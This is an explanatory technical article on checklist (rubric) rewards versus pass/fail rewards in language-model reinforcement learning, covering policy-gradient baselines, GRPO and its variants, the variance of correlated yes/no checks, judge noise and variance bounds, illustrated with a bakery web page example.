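# Checklist rewards and pass/fail rewards in reinforcement learning: variance, correlation and training stability

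## What are checklist and pass/fail rewards, and how does a model learn from them?

Reinforcement learning is one way to train a language model further once it can write fluent text. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely. The simplest kind is the pass/fail reward, which many papers call a "binary reward". It gives 1 to an acceptable answer and 0 to any other. A checklist reward, or rubric reward, splits the task into yes/no requirements and scores an answer by the share of them it meets. Pass/fail rewards suit mathematics and code, where a program can often check whether an answer is correct. Checklists came into use in training mainly in 2025, for open-ended tasks such as medical advice, which have no single correct answer.

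### One web page, five requirements

Suppose a prompt asks for a short web page for a neighbourhood bakery. The bakery's name must be in the heading, the page must give opening hours for all seven days, the order link must open the order form, the text must stay under 120 words, and the tone must be friendly without overselling. Each of these requirements is a check. The model writes three pages. Page A passes all five checks. Page B fails only the length check, at 131 words. Page C is curt, with just twenty words and no name, hours or link.

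| | Page A | Page B | Page C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the heading | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hours for seven days | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Working order link | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Under 120 words | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Friendly tone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Pass/fail reward** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Checklist reward** | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The pass/fail reward gives B and C the same score. The checklist reward scores B close to A and gives C a little partial credit for being short, as almost any stub would be.

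Write v₁, …, v_K for the verdicts on the K checks, each of them 0 or 1. The plain checklist reward is their average:

R = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

Some requirements matter more than others, and a weighted checklist reward gives each check a weight w:

R = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_Kv_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the list is, so rewards stay comparable across prompts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets the weights by category: 1.0 for an essential check, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one, and 0.9 for a "pitfall", which is worded so that avoiding the error counts as a pass. If the bakery's name and hours are essential, the link and word limit important and the tone optional, Page B scores 3.0/3.7, or 0.81. It would have scored 0.73 if it had missed only the hours, and 0.92 if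 it had missed only the tone. The plain average is 0.8 in all three cases.

Strict success means satisfying every check on the list. It equals the product v₁ × v₂ × … × v_K, which is 1 only if no verdict is 0. For the bakery page, the pass/fail reward is strict success. In general the two can differ, because a judge can accept or reject a page as a whole without a list, and a page can satisfy every listed check but be poor in some way the list leaves out. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) defines a response as acceptable if and only if the answer to every question on its checklist is yes, so whoever writes the checklist must include every requirement for an acceptable response.

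With one check (K = 1), the average and the product both equal v₁. A pass/fail reward is therefore a checklist with a single entry, such as "does the final answer match the reference?" Gunjal and colleagues describe the rewards for mathematics and code this way.

### Who gives the verdict

The judge can be a program or a model, and one list can use both. A simple rule counts the words on the bakery page. A unit test, a small program that tests one piece of behaviour, opens the page and follows the link. Neither can assess tone well, so a language model reads the page and the wording of the check, then answers yes or no. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their judge. They also tried a variant in which the judge reads the whole list and returns one overall rating from 1 to 10. The formulas above don't apply to that variant because its reward isn't an average of separate verdicts.

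Because answers can be hard to judge, earlier training from human feedback relied on a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes how later training could do without the learned reward model where a program can compare the final answer with the known one or run the code against its tests. DeepSeek-R1 made this approach famous in January 2025, when pass/fail-style rewards led a base model to produce long step-by-step reasoning without fine-tuning on worked reasoning examples.

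Open-ended tasks had no such program, but they did have checklists, which were mostly used to grade finished models. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the rubric back to educational measurement and distinguishes holistic rubrics (one overall judgement), analytic rubrics (a score for each dimension) and atomic rubrics, such as the bakery list, in which every item is a minimal yes/no question. In the summer of 2025, *Rubrics as Rewards* and Apple's checklist method, RLCF, turned lists of this kind into training signals, and language models wrote the checks for tens of thousands of prompts.

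### From a reward to an update

A language model assigns a probability π(y) to every answer y it could write to a given prompt. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, and training aims to raise the expected reward, the sum of π(y)R(y) over all possible answers. Nobody can compute that sum, since the number of possible answers is astronomical. The way round it is to rewrite its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the sum fastest:

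∇ Σ π(y)R(y) = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

The last step uses the identity ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y). The result is an average over the model's own answers, weighted by their probabilities, so it can be estimated by sampling. The gradient ∇log π(y) is called the score function, written s, and gives the direction in parameter space that makes answer y more likely. Each training step samples an answer, computes R times s, and moves the parameters a little in that direction. This estimate is the oldest form of the policy gradient, REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. The reward never needs a gradient, so it can come from a word counter or a click test as well as from a neural network.

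In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that it makes sense to treat a language model's whole answer as one action, because the reward arrives only when the text is complete. The score of an answer is then the sum of the scores of its tokens (the word pieces the model uses to build text), and the same reward applies to every token.

With a raw pass/fail reward, Pages B and C contribute nothing to the update, since their reward is 0. The model learns only from its successes. Subtracting a fixed number b, the baseline, changes this. The estimate becomes

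(R − b) s

and a rejected answer now has a negative weight, which pushes its probability down. It may look as if an arbitrary b must distort the direction of learning, but the average of b·s over all answers is b Σ π(y)∇log π(y) = b ∇ Σ π(y), and the probabilities always sum to 1, so this gradient is zero. The baseline leaves the mean of the estimate where it was. The argument needs one condition, that b does not depend on the answer it is applied to.

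The baseline does change the variance, the average squared distance of an estimate from its mean. For example, suppose a toy model with one parameter writes an acceptable page with probability p = 0.25, where p is the logistic function of the parameter. The score is 0.75 for an acceptable page and −0.25 for an unacceptable one, and the true gradient is p(1 − p) = 0.1875.

| Baseline b | Estimate, accepted page | Estimate, rejected page | Mean | Variance |
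|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.105 |
| 0.25 (mean reward) | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.047 |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.574 |

Using the mean reward as the baseline cuts the variance by more than half, but it is not the best choice here. In *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Weaver and Tao (2001) cite Dayan's result for systems with two possible outputs. The variance is smallest when b is the average found by weighting each output's expected reward by the other output's probability, which gives 0.75 in this case. The variance falls to zero there only because the model is so small. In the last row, a baseline of −1 has the same effect as adding one point to every reward. This doesn't change how the pages compare with each other, but it makes the estimate more than five times as noisy as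 with no baseline.

How much noise matters in practice is debatable. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that high variance is a smaller problem for language models than for agents trained from scratch, because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible continuations. In their runs with models based on Llama-7B, the setting with the highest variance and no bias reached the highest reward, ahead of settings that reduced variance but biased the estimate. Those runs used a learned reward model that gives every answer a graded score, so they are weak evidence about sparse 0/1 rewards or inconsistent judges. They are also not evidence against baselines, which reduce variance without adding bias.

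### Comparing the answers in a group

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard method, gets its baseline from a second network that learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that this network is typically about as large as the model in training, and introduces Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to avoid it. In GRPO, the model writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, and the group's mean reward is the baseline. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this leaves two copies of the model in memory instead of three, the one in training and a reference copy. The original GRPO runs used groups of 64 answers, while Gunjal and colleagues used 16.

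GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The weight that answer i receives in the update, its advantage, is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R₁, …, R_G) / (standard deviation of R₁, …, R_G)

and the update is the average of Aᵢsᵢ over the group. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from the reference copy, which the arithmetic below leaves aside.

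Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a variant without the division, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"):

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean of R₁, …, R_G

They objected that the division gives some prompts more weight than others. They also removed a division by answer length because it softened the penalty on long wrong answers.

The leave-one-out baseline is older. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, used the other samples for the same input as the baseline, and Ahmadian and colleagues brought the method to language models trained on human preferences:

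Aᵢ = Rᵢ − bᵢ, where bᵢ is the mean reward of the other G − 1 answers

This choice respects the condition that the baseline must not depend on the answer in question. The group mean breaks it, because Rᵢ is itself one of the G numbers in the mean. The damage is easy to work out. The other answers' rewards are independent of sᵢ and drop out on average, while the answer's own reward, with its share of 1/G, takes away 1/G of the gradient. What remains is (G − 1)/G of the true gradient, the factor that *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives for pass/fail rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove the stronger statement that the two advantages differ by this factor for every single answer:

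Rᵢ − mean = ((G − 1)/G) × (Rᵢ − bᵢ)

The update is a quarter too short with four answers and less than 2% too short with 64. Its direction is still right, and a larger learning rate makes up the difference. The advantages in Dr. GRPO and leave-one-out therefore differ only by a constant factor for a given group size. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes from group to group, so no single learning rate can compensate for it. All three methods remain in everyday use. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training on one or a few graphics processors, starts from GRPO and treats Dr. GRPO and leave-one-out as part of a "variant toolbox".

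Adding a Page D to the bakery group shows how the formulas work. Page D has the name in the heading and keeps to the word limit, but it lacks the hours and the link and reads like a hard sell. It therefore fails under the pass/fail reward and scores 0.4 on the checklist. The standard deviation in the table is calculated with G as the divisor, as in Bay and Yearick.

| | Page A | Page B | Page C | Page D |
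|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass/fail reward** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| **Checklist reward** | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| GRPO | 1.26 | 0.63 | −1.26 | −0.63 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.53 | 0.27 | −0.53 | −0.27 |

For pass/fail rewards, the GRPO advantages depend only on p̂, the fraction of the group that passes. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, give them as √((1 − p̂)/p̂) for an answer that passes and −√(p̂/(1 − p̂)) for one that fails. When one answer in four passes, these are √3 and −1/√3, the values in the table.

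The pass/fail update makes pages like B less likely, just as strongly as it does pages like the stub C, while the checklist update makes pages like B more likely. Which update is better depends on why the bakery set the word limit. If a 131-word page is useless to the bakery, say because it does not fit the template, it is right to make such pages less likely, as pass/fail does. If the limit was only a preference, the checklist is closer to what the bakery wants. If the model had written a fourth failing page instead of Page A, every pass/fail reward and advantage would have been 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the group, whereas the checklist would still have ranked the pages.

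### Variance and correlation of yes/no verdicts

Whether a checklist gives a steadier reward than a single verdict depends on how its checks vary together. For yes/no variables the formulas are short. If a check passes with probability p, its mean is p. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the mean of its square is p as well, so its variance is

p − p² = p(1 − p)

This is largest, 0.25, when the check passes half the time, and it is zero when the check always passes or always fails.

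Covariance measures whether two checks pass together more often than chance would have it. For checks with pass rates p₁ and p₂ it is

P(both pass) − p₁p₂

and the correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)), which puts it between −1 and 1. Independent checks have ρ = 0.

The four bakery pages show both positive and negative correlation. The hours and the link both appear on A and B and are both missing from C and D, so their correlation in this group is 1, and the second check adds no information to the first. The hours and the word limit are negatively correlated, since a page that lists seven days of opening times has fewer words to spare. The hours check passes on half of the pages, the word limit on three quarters, and both pass only on Page A, so the covariance is 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125 and the correlation is about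 −0.58. Estimating a correlation with any confidence would take many more answers than these four.

Two yes/no checks with different pass rates can never have a correlation of 1, however closely they are related. If one passes 90% of the time and the other 50%, they can both pass at most 50% of the time, so their correlation ρ is at most 0.05/0.15, or one third. A low correlation between an easy check and a hard one is therefore poor evidence that they measure different things.

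The variance of a reward can also come from two sources. The first is the response contrast, which reflects real differences between answers to the same prompt, such as Page A being better than Page C. This is the signal the model learns from. The second is judge noise, the variation that appears when a judge gives different verdicts on the same answer. The total variance is the variance of the answers' average rewards over repeated judging, plus the variance of the verdicts on each answer, averaged across answers. A word counter adds nothing to the second term because it always gives the same answer the same verdict. A language model that calls Page A friendly four times out of five contributes a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on the tone check.

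## How much does averaging correlated checks reduce the reward's variance?

A check that passes 80% of the time has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Averaging five such checks reduces the variance to 0.032 if they are independent, but only to 0.070 if each pair has a correlation of 0.3. With the same correlation, averaging twenty checks reduces it to 0.054, which is still more than with five independent checks.

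### The formula and its floor

The variance of a sum equals the sum of the covariances between all its terms, where each term's covariance with itself is its variance. Averaging divides the sum by K, which divides the variance by K²:

Var(R) = [Σ Var(v_k) + 2 Σ Cov(v_k, v_l)] / K²

The first sum runs over the K checks and the second over the K(K − 1)/2 pairs of checks. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses this expression for the verdicts on one fixed answer. If those verdicts are independent, the covariances are zero, which is how the paper derives its upper bound of 1/(4K) on the variance.

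Suppose that every check has the same variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation ρ. Each covariance is then ρσ², and

Var(R) = [Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²] / K² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

The formula is still exact when correlations differ between pairs of checks, as long as the checks have equal variances and ρ is the average pairwise correlation.

Adding checks shrinks only the second term, so the variance of the average never falls below the first, ρσ². The covariances soon outweigh the variances in the sum because there are many more of them. Twenty checks have 20 variances but form 190 pairs, each with its own covariance.

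Dividing σ² by the variance of the average gives the equivalent number of independent checks:

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

As K grows, the equivalent number of independent checks approaches 1/ρ. The table shows the variance for checks that pass 80% of the time, with the equivalent number in brackets.

| Checks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 (1) | 0.160 (1) | 0.160 (1) | 0.160 (1) |
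| 5 | 0.032 (5) | 0.045 (3.6) | 0.070 (2.3) | 0.109 (1.5) |
| 20 | 0.008 (20) | 0.023 (6.9) | 0.054 (3.0) | 0.099 (1.6) |
| 100 | 0.002 (100) | 0.017 (9.2) | 0.049 (3.3) | 0.097 (1.7) |
| No limit | 0 | 0.016 (10) | 0.048 (3.3) | 0.096 (1.7) |

At a correlation of ρ = 0.3, going from five checks to twenty requires four times as many verdicts but adds the equivalent of less than one independent check. Five checks with a correlation of 0.1 reduce the variance more than twenty with a correlation of 0.3.

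The equivalent number comes from survey statistics, where it measures how many independent people a sample of similar people is equivalent to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits it to Kish (1965) and applies it to a panel of nine language models that voted on how pairs of sentences relate. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and even an unlimited panel with that correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6. The first five models already gave 90% of the full panel's equivalent number. The same arithmetic applies to a checklist, although a checklist usually has one judge answering several questions rather than several judges answering one.

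Measured correlations between criteria can be high too. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports correlations between five criteria over 210 attempts by AI agents. The lowest of the ten pairwise correlations was 0.45, between having the facts right and presenting them usably. If the criteria had equal variances, averaging all five would reduce variance by at most as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), a single underlying factor accounted for 71% of the variance in nine scoring dimensions. If every pair of dimensions were equally correlated, the nine would be equivalent to 1/0.71, or about 1.4, independent ones.

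Deleting three of the five consulting criteria on this evidence would be a mistake, because the equivalent number describes the variance of an average, and a criterion can matter for other reasons. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* also examined which criteria determined whether an attempt was acceptable, and found that each of the five contributed something distinct.

### Unequal weights and duplicates

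With weights w and total weight W, each check's share of the reward is w/W. Repeating the derivation with these shares gives

Var(R) = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ) Σw²/W²]

Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, derive the same expression as an upper bound while proving that averaging reduces the reward's variance. Their version replaces K with W²/Σw², the effective number of checks under the weights. This number equals K when all weights are equal and falls towards 1 as the weight concentrates on one check.

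The bakery weights, which run from 1.0 for the name and the hours down to 0.3 for the tone, give 3.7²/3.07, or about 4.5 effective checks out of five. At ρ = 0.3 the variance is 0.073, compared with 0.070 for equal weights, so weights this mild hardly matter. A list with one check of weight 10 and ten checks of weight 1 has only 3.6 effective checks out of eleven, and a correlation of 0.3 reduces them to the equivalent of about two independent checks.

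In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) use W²/Σw² to argue that a list of criteria averages away a judge's mistakes. They assume that mistakes on different criteria are independent and have equal variance, and they warn that correlated or systematic mistakes do not average away. For most real lists, W²/Σw² therefore overstates how much averaging reduces the variance from those mistakes.

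Assuming that all checks have equal variance can also be misleading. Ignoring covariances, a check with weight w and pass rate p contributes w²p(1 − p) to the numerator of the reward's variance. An essential check of weight 1 that passes 98% of the time contributes 0.020, while an optional check of weight 0.3 that passes half the time contributes 0.023. The optional check therefore has slightly more influence on how the rewards differ, despite its much smaller weight.

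Duplicate checks give a requirement unintended extra weight. If one of five independent checks is listed three times in different words, the list has seven entries, but the reward is the same as with five checks weighted 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3. The effective number of checks falls to 49/13, or 3.8, so the variance rises from 0.032 to 0.042 even though the list is longer. The repeated requirement also now makes up three sevenths of the reward.

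Reworded criteria are harder to spot than exact copies. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests removing one criterion and asking whether anything changes except the allocation of points. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) tests for overlap by editing an answer to make one criterion pass or fail, then checking whether the results for other criteria on the same list also change. In a list written by experts, which was the most redundant of those compared, 53% of the criteria showed some redundancy when the edits were meant to produce a pass and 29% when they were meant to produce a failure. Criteria that change together after an edit are better evidence of overlap than a correlation, because two unrelated requirements can also be correlated if strong answers tend to meet both.

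### Nested checks

Some checks depend on others without duplicating them. Suppose a web page loads 90% of the time and its order button works 50% of the time. The button can only work if the page loads, so the two checks pass together as often as their pass rates allow. Their correlation is only one third, the maximum worked out earlier, even though the logical dependence is complete.

For any nested pair in which the easier check passes with probability a and the harder one with probability b, both pass with probability b. The covariance is b − ab, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives

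ρ = √[b(1 − a) / (a(1 − b))]

If the model improves until the button works 80% of the time, while the page still loads 90% of the time, the correlation doubles to 2/3 even though neither check has changed. Correlations therefore depend on the model's answers as well as the checklist, so an estimate from the start of training can be wrong by the end.

The nested pair's average reward is 0 for the 10% of pages that do not load, 0.5 for the 40% that load with a broken button, and 1 for the other 50%. Its variance is 0.11, compared with 0.085 for independent checks with the same pass rates. The extra variance separates pages that do not load from pages with one fault, a distinction a designer may well want. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* tells reviewers not to flag prerequisites as redundant when they measure something distinct, such as "code compiles"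 and "passes tests".

### Negative correlation

Negatively correlated checks reduce the variance faster than independent ones, but there is a limit to how negative they can be. A variance cannot fall below zero, so 1 + (K − 1)ρ cannot either, and the average correlation must satisfy

ρ ≥ −1/(K − 1)

The lowest possible average correlation between pairs is −1 for two checks, −0.25 for five and about −0.05 for twenty. A single pair in a long list can still have a strongly negative correlation, like the bakery's opening hours and word limit at −0.58, but the other pairs' correlations must be high enough to keep the average from falling below the limit.

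At the limit, the reward cannot distinguish between answers. Suppose there are five checks, every answer fails exactly one, and each check is failed equally often. Each check then passes 80% of the time, and the correlation between any two checks is exactly −0.25. Every answer scores 0.8, so the variance is zero and group normalisation has no differences to work with. The answers may still differ a great deal, but their differences cancel in the average.

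A shared token budget can push correlations down. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) put three maths problems into one prompt and capped the whole response at 8,000 tokens, so more reasoning on the first problem could leave too few tokens to answer the third. They point out that the shared cap makes the three verdicts dependent, which adds a covariance term to the variance of the average. The sign of this term is not obvious, because spending tokens on one problem at the expense of another lowers it, but a model that is concise throughout finishes more of all three, which raises it.

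### Splitting the variance into contrast and noise

So far a lower variance has looked like an improvement, but this depends on what the averaging removes. Let q be the probability that the judge passes a particular answer on a particular check. The judge's verdict on that answer has mean q and variance q(1 − q). The law of total variance puts the split into response contrast and judge noise as a formula:

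Var(v) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

The first term is the contrast, and the second, an average over the answers, is the noise. If p is the average of q, the contrast is E[q²] − p² and the noise is p − E[q²]. Their sum is always p(1 − p), because the E[q²] terms cancel.

Because of this cancellation, nobody can tell a consistent judge from a random one using only one verdict per answer on a single check. Suppose one judge is perfectly consistent and passes 80% of the answers, while another ignores the answers and passes each with probability 0.8. Both judges' verdicts have a variance of 0.16, but it is all contrast for the first judge and all noise for the second. *RAR^2* (2026) makes the same point in proposing a filter for unreliable checks, and asks for repeated verdicts on each answer. Averaging J independent verdicts on each answer leaves the contrast unchanged and divides the noise by J.

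*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies the same law to benchmark scores. It calls the variation between a model's answers to one question "prediction noise" because it makes models harder to compare. In training, however, the algorithm learns from this variation, so it isn't noise there.

For a checklist, the covariances split in the same way:

Cov(v_k, v_l) = Cov(q_k, q_l) + E[Cov(v_k, v_l given the answer)]

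The first term is positive when answers that satisfy one check tend to satisfy the other. The second is positive when the judge is too generous or too harsh on both checks in the same reading. Each part of the variance therefore has its own correlation, floor and equivalent number of checks.

Suppose a judge passes 85% of pages with probability 0.92 and the remaining 15% with probability 0.12. The overall pass rate is 80%, and the variance is 0.16, with about 0.08 from contrast between pages and 0.08 from noise in the judge's verdicts. Now average twenty such checks in two situations. In the first, the contrast has a correlation of 0.6 between checks and the noise has none. In the second, the two correlations are swapped.

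| Twenty checks | Contrast correlated | Noise correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Response contrast | 0.0496 | 0.0040 |
| Judge noise | 0.0040 | 0.0496 |
| Total variance | 0.0536 | 0.0536 |
| Share that is signal | 93% | 7% |

In both columns, the ordinary correlation between single verdicts is 0.3 and the total variance is 0.054, as at the start of this section. But averaging turns an equal mixture of signal and noise into nearly all signal in the first column and nearly all noise in the second. The variance floor ρσ² is desirable when it consists of real differences between answers. Independence between checks is clearly desirable only for the judge's errors.

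The two columns can be told apart by judging the same answers in two separate runs and correlating the verdicts on one check from the first run with the verdicts on another check from the second. If the runs are independent, run-to-run shifts in the judge's strictness cancel on average, leaving only the covariance of the contrast. In the second column, four complete rounds of verdicts would also cut the noise to 0.0124 and raise the signal's share from 7% to 24%.

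However, none of this detects an error that the judge makes every time. If a judge always mistakes a confident tone for accuracy, that mistake is part of q and counts as response contrast. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) audited twelve language models as essay graders and found that averaging repeated calls made the scores more stable but not more accurate. "Signal" in the table therefore means repeatable differences, some of which can be wrong.

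### Why answers pass several checks together

The most obvious cause of correlation between checks is a common ability. A model that understands a medical question will tend to name the right drug, give the right dose and mention the right warning. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward on this idea, which it takes from the theory of school tests. It assumes that each answer has a single hidden quality, that each check is more likely to pass as quality rises, and that the verdicts are independent once the quality is known. Under these assumptions, the correlation between checks comes entirely from differences in quality between answers.

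One test measured how well an answer's other verdicts predict a verdict held out from the list. The measure was the chance that an answer that passes the held-out check gets a higher prediction than one that fails it, which is 50% for guessing. It averaged 65.8% across four datasets, so the verdicts share a common factor, but that factor leaves much of each verdict unexplained. Some of it could also come from the judge, which gave one verdict per answer and check.

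Nesting and duplication produce the same kind of correlation, since one change to the answer changes the results of several checks. Differences in difficulty between prompts also make checks correlate, but only when answers to different prompts are pooled. For example, two checks might be independent within every prompt, with each passing 90% of the time on easy prompts and 50% on hard ones. Pooling equal numbers of answers to easy and hard prompts then gives a correlation of 0.19. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so difficulty is constant and this correlation disappears. The high correlations from the consulting tasks come from pooled attempts, so they may overstate the correlation during training.

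### Why a judge errs on several checks at once

Educational researchers have long known that a teacher who likes an essay tends to give it higher marks for grammar, structure and argument alike. They call this the halo effect. Sunkavalli defines it as correlation between a rater's sub-scores beyond what true ability explains. The raw correlations between the judges' sub-scores ran from 0.48 to 0.79, mostly because good writers are good at several things. After a statistical model removed the effects of the essays' overall quality and the judges' severity, an average correlation of 0.26 remained.

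Part of the residual correlation arises because the judge scores all five dimensions in one call. When six of the cheaper models scored each dimension in a separate call, the median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. In the formula for equal variances, this raises the equivalent number of independent errors from 2.2 to 3.0 out of five. That is a useful gain, but the same features of an essay can still skew all five scores. Human raters also show this halo effect, and Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that it was stronger in language models when both scored the same essays on the same scales. Some of the residual correlation may also be a stable bias, which would appear as contrast in the split above and which repeated scoring would not remove.

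Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared judging a whole list of checks in one prompt with using a separate prompt for each check. The checks were yes/no questions about medical and scientific answers. The single prompt took much less compute, but it made verdicts less repeatable in seven of eight settings. In all eight, it increased the share of groups in which every answer got the same reward. It also made the smaller of the two judges, with 3 billion parameters, more lenient at every position in the list, especially in the early and middle parts. The larger judge changed much less. The researchers did not measure the correlation between errors, so this evidence is indirect, but averaging over checks cannot remove a shared error such as a shift towards "yes" across the whole list.

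Giving different checks to different judges may still leave their errors correlated. The nine models in Kohli's panel came from seven model families and still made many of the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and decision models, a different kind of judge. It suggests several causes, including unwritten conventions that the human raters followed and overly literal readings of the criteria. If unwritten conventions cause the errors, rewriting the check to include them may help more than changing the judge.

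## Why can a graded score give less noisy policy gradients than a pass/fail reward?

Among all rewards between 0 and 1 with a given mean, a pass/fail reward has the largest variance. A graded score with the same mean therefore varies less, and if the pass/fail reward is a random rounding of that score, the pass/fail reward also gives a noisier policy gradient. In practice the two rewards rarely have the same mean. Answers that satisfy 80% of a checklist on average may pass every check only a third of the time. Which reward varies more then depends on how often the checks pass.

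### The upper limit on a score's variance

Let R be any reward between 0 and 1, with mean μ. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so R² ≤ R and the mean of R² is at most μ. It follows that

Var(R) = E[R²] − μ² ≤ μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ)

The Bhatia–Davis inequality limits the variance of a reward R between 0 and 1 to E[R](1 − E[R]). The variance is below this limit by E[R(1 − R)], which is zero for a pass/fail reward and positive for a score that sometimes gives partial credit. Such a score therefore has lower variance than a pass/fail reward with the same mean.

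In the earlier example of a page that must load before its order button can work, the mean reward is 0.7, so the variance can be at most 0.21. The variance calculated there was 0.11. The whole difference comes from the 40% of pages that score 0.5, which lower the variance by 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10.

Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, apply the inequality to checklist scores in a system where one model writes tasks for another. They reward the task-writing model for tasks with a mean score near 0.5, where the limit on variance peaks at 0.25, and keep only tasks with a mean between 0.2 and 0.8, where the limit is at least 0.16. This filter would guarantee a variance of at least 0.16 with a pass/fail reward, but it guarantees none with a checklist reward because the inequality only limits the variance from above. For example, if every answer scores 0.5, the mean is ideal but the variance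 is zero.

### Replacing a score with a coin flip

The inequality is about rewards, but one comparison carries over exactly to gradients. Let R(y) be a graded score, and let B be a pass/fail reward that comes from flipping a biased coin, so that an answer worth 0.8 passes with probability 0.8. The flip depends on the answer only through R(y). For any given answer, B averages R(y), so

E[Bs] = E[Rs]

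and both rewards have the same expected policy gradient. The second moment, the average squared length of the estimate, is different. Since B² = B, and writing ‖s‖ for the length of the score function,

E[B²‖s‖²] − E[R²‖s‖²] = E[R‖s‖²] − E[R²‖s‖²] = E[R(1 − R)‖s‖²]

The means are equal, so the variance rises by this amount too. The increase is never negative, and it is zero only if no answer with partial credit influences the gradient.

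Suppose that half of a model's answers have a graded score of 0.4 and half have a score of 0.8. The graded score has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.04. A pass/fail reward that passes each answer with probability equal to its score has the same mean, but its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Differences between the answers still contribute 0.04 of that variance. The other 0.20, or five sixths, is noise from the random pass/fail outcomes, and it is the average of the variances for the two kinds of answer, 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.8 × 0.2.

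Suppose the model has one parameter, and the derivative of the log-probability with respect to it is 0.5 for the better answer and −0.5 for the worse one. The true gradient is 0.1. The table gives the variance of the gradient estimate from a single answer.

| Baseline | Graded score | Coin flip | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 (mean reward) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The baseline removes all the variance from the graded estimate, which is only possible in a model this small. It can't remove the variance of 0.05 that the coin adds to the coin-flip estimate, because the coin is flipped after the baseline is fixed. With the mean reward as the baseline, the coin-flip estimate needs 500 answers before its standard error falls to a tenth of the gradient. A leave-one-out baseline makes the estimate slightly noisier, because it averages the noisy coin flips of the other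 answers.

This result is a case of the Rao–Blackwell theorem. Averaging over a source of randomness leaves the mean of an estimate unchanged and cannot raise its variance. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* to questions with a known answer. Normally, a model writes its reasoning, samples a final answer and gets a reward of 1 if that answer matches the reference. Their method instead uses the probability that the model would give the reference answer after that reasoning. They prove that the gradient keeps its expected value and that its variance cannot increase. The proof assumes that only one string is correct. If the judge would accept both "8/5" and "1.6", the probability of one of them understates the chance of success, so the method no longer has the same objective as the pass/fail reward.

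*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves a similar result for a gradient with a leave-one-out baseline. According to *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), explicit use of the technique in language-model training is only beginning.

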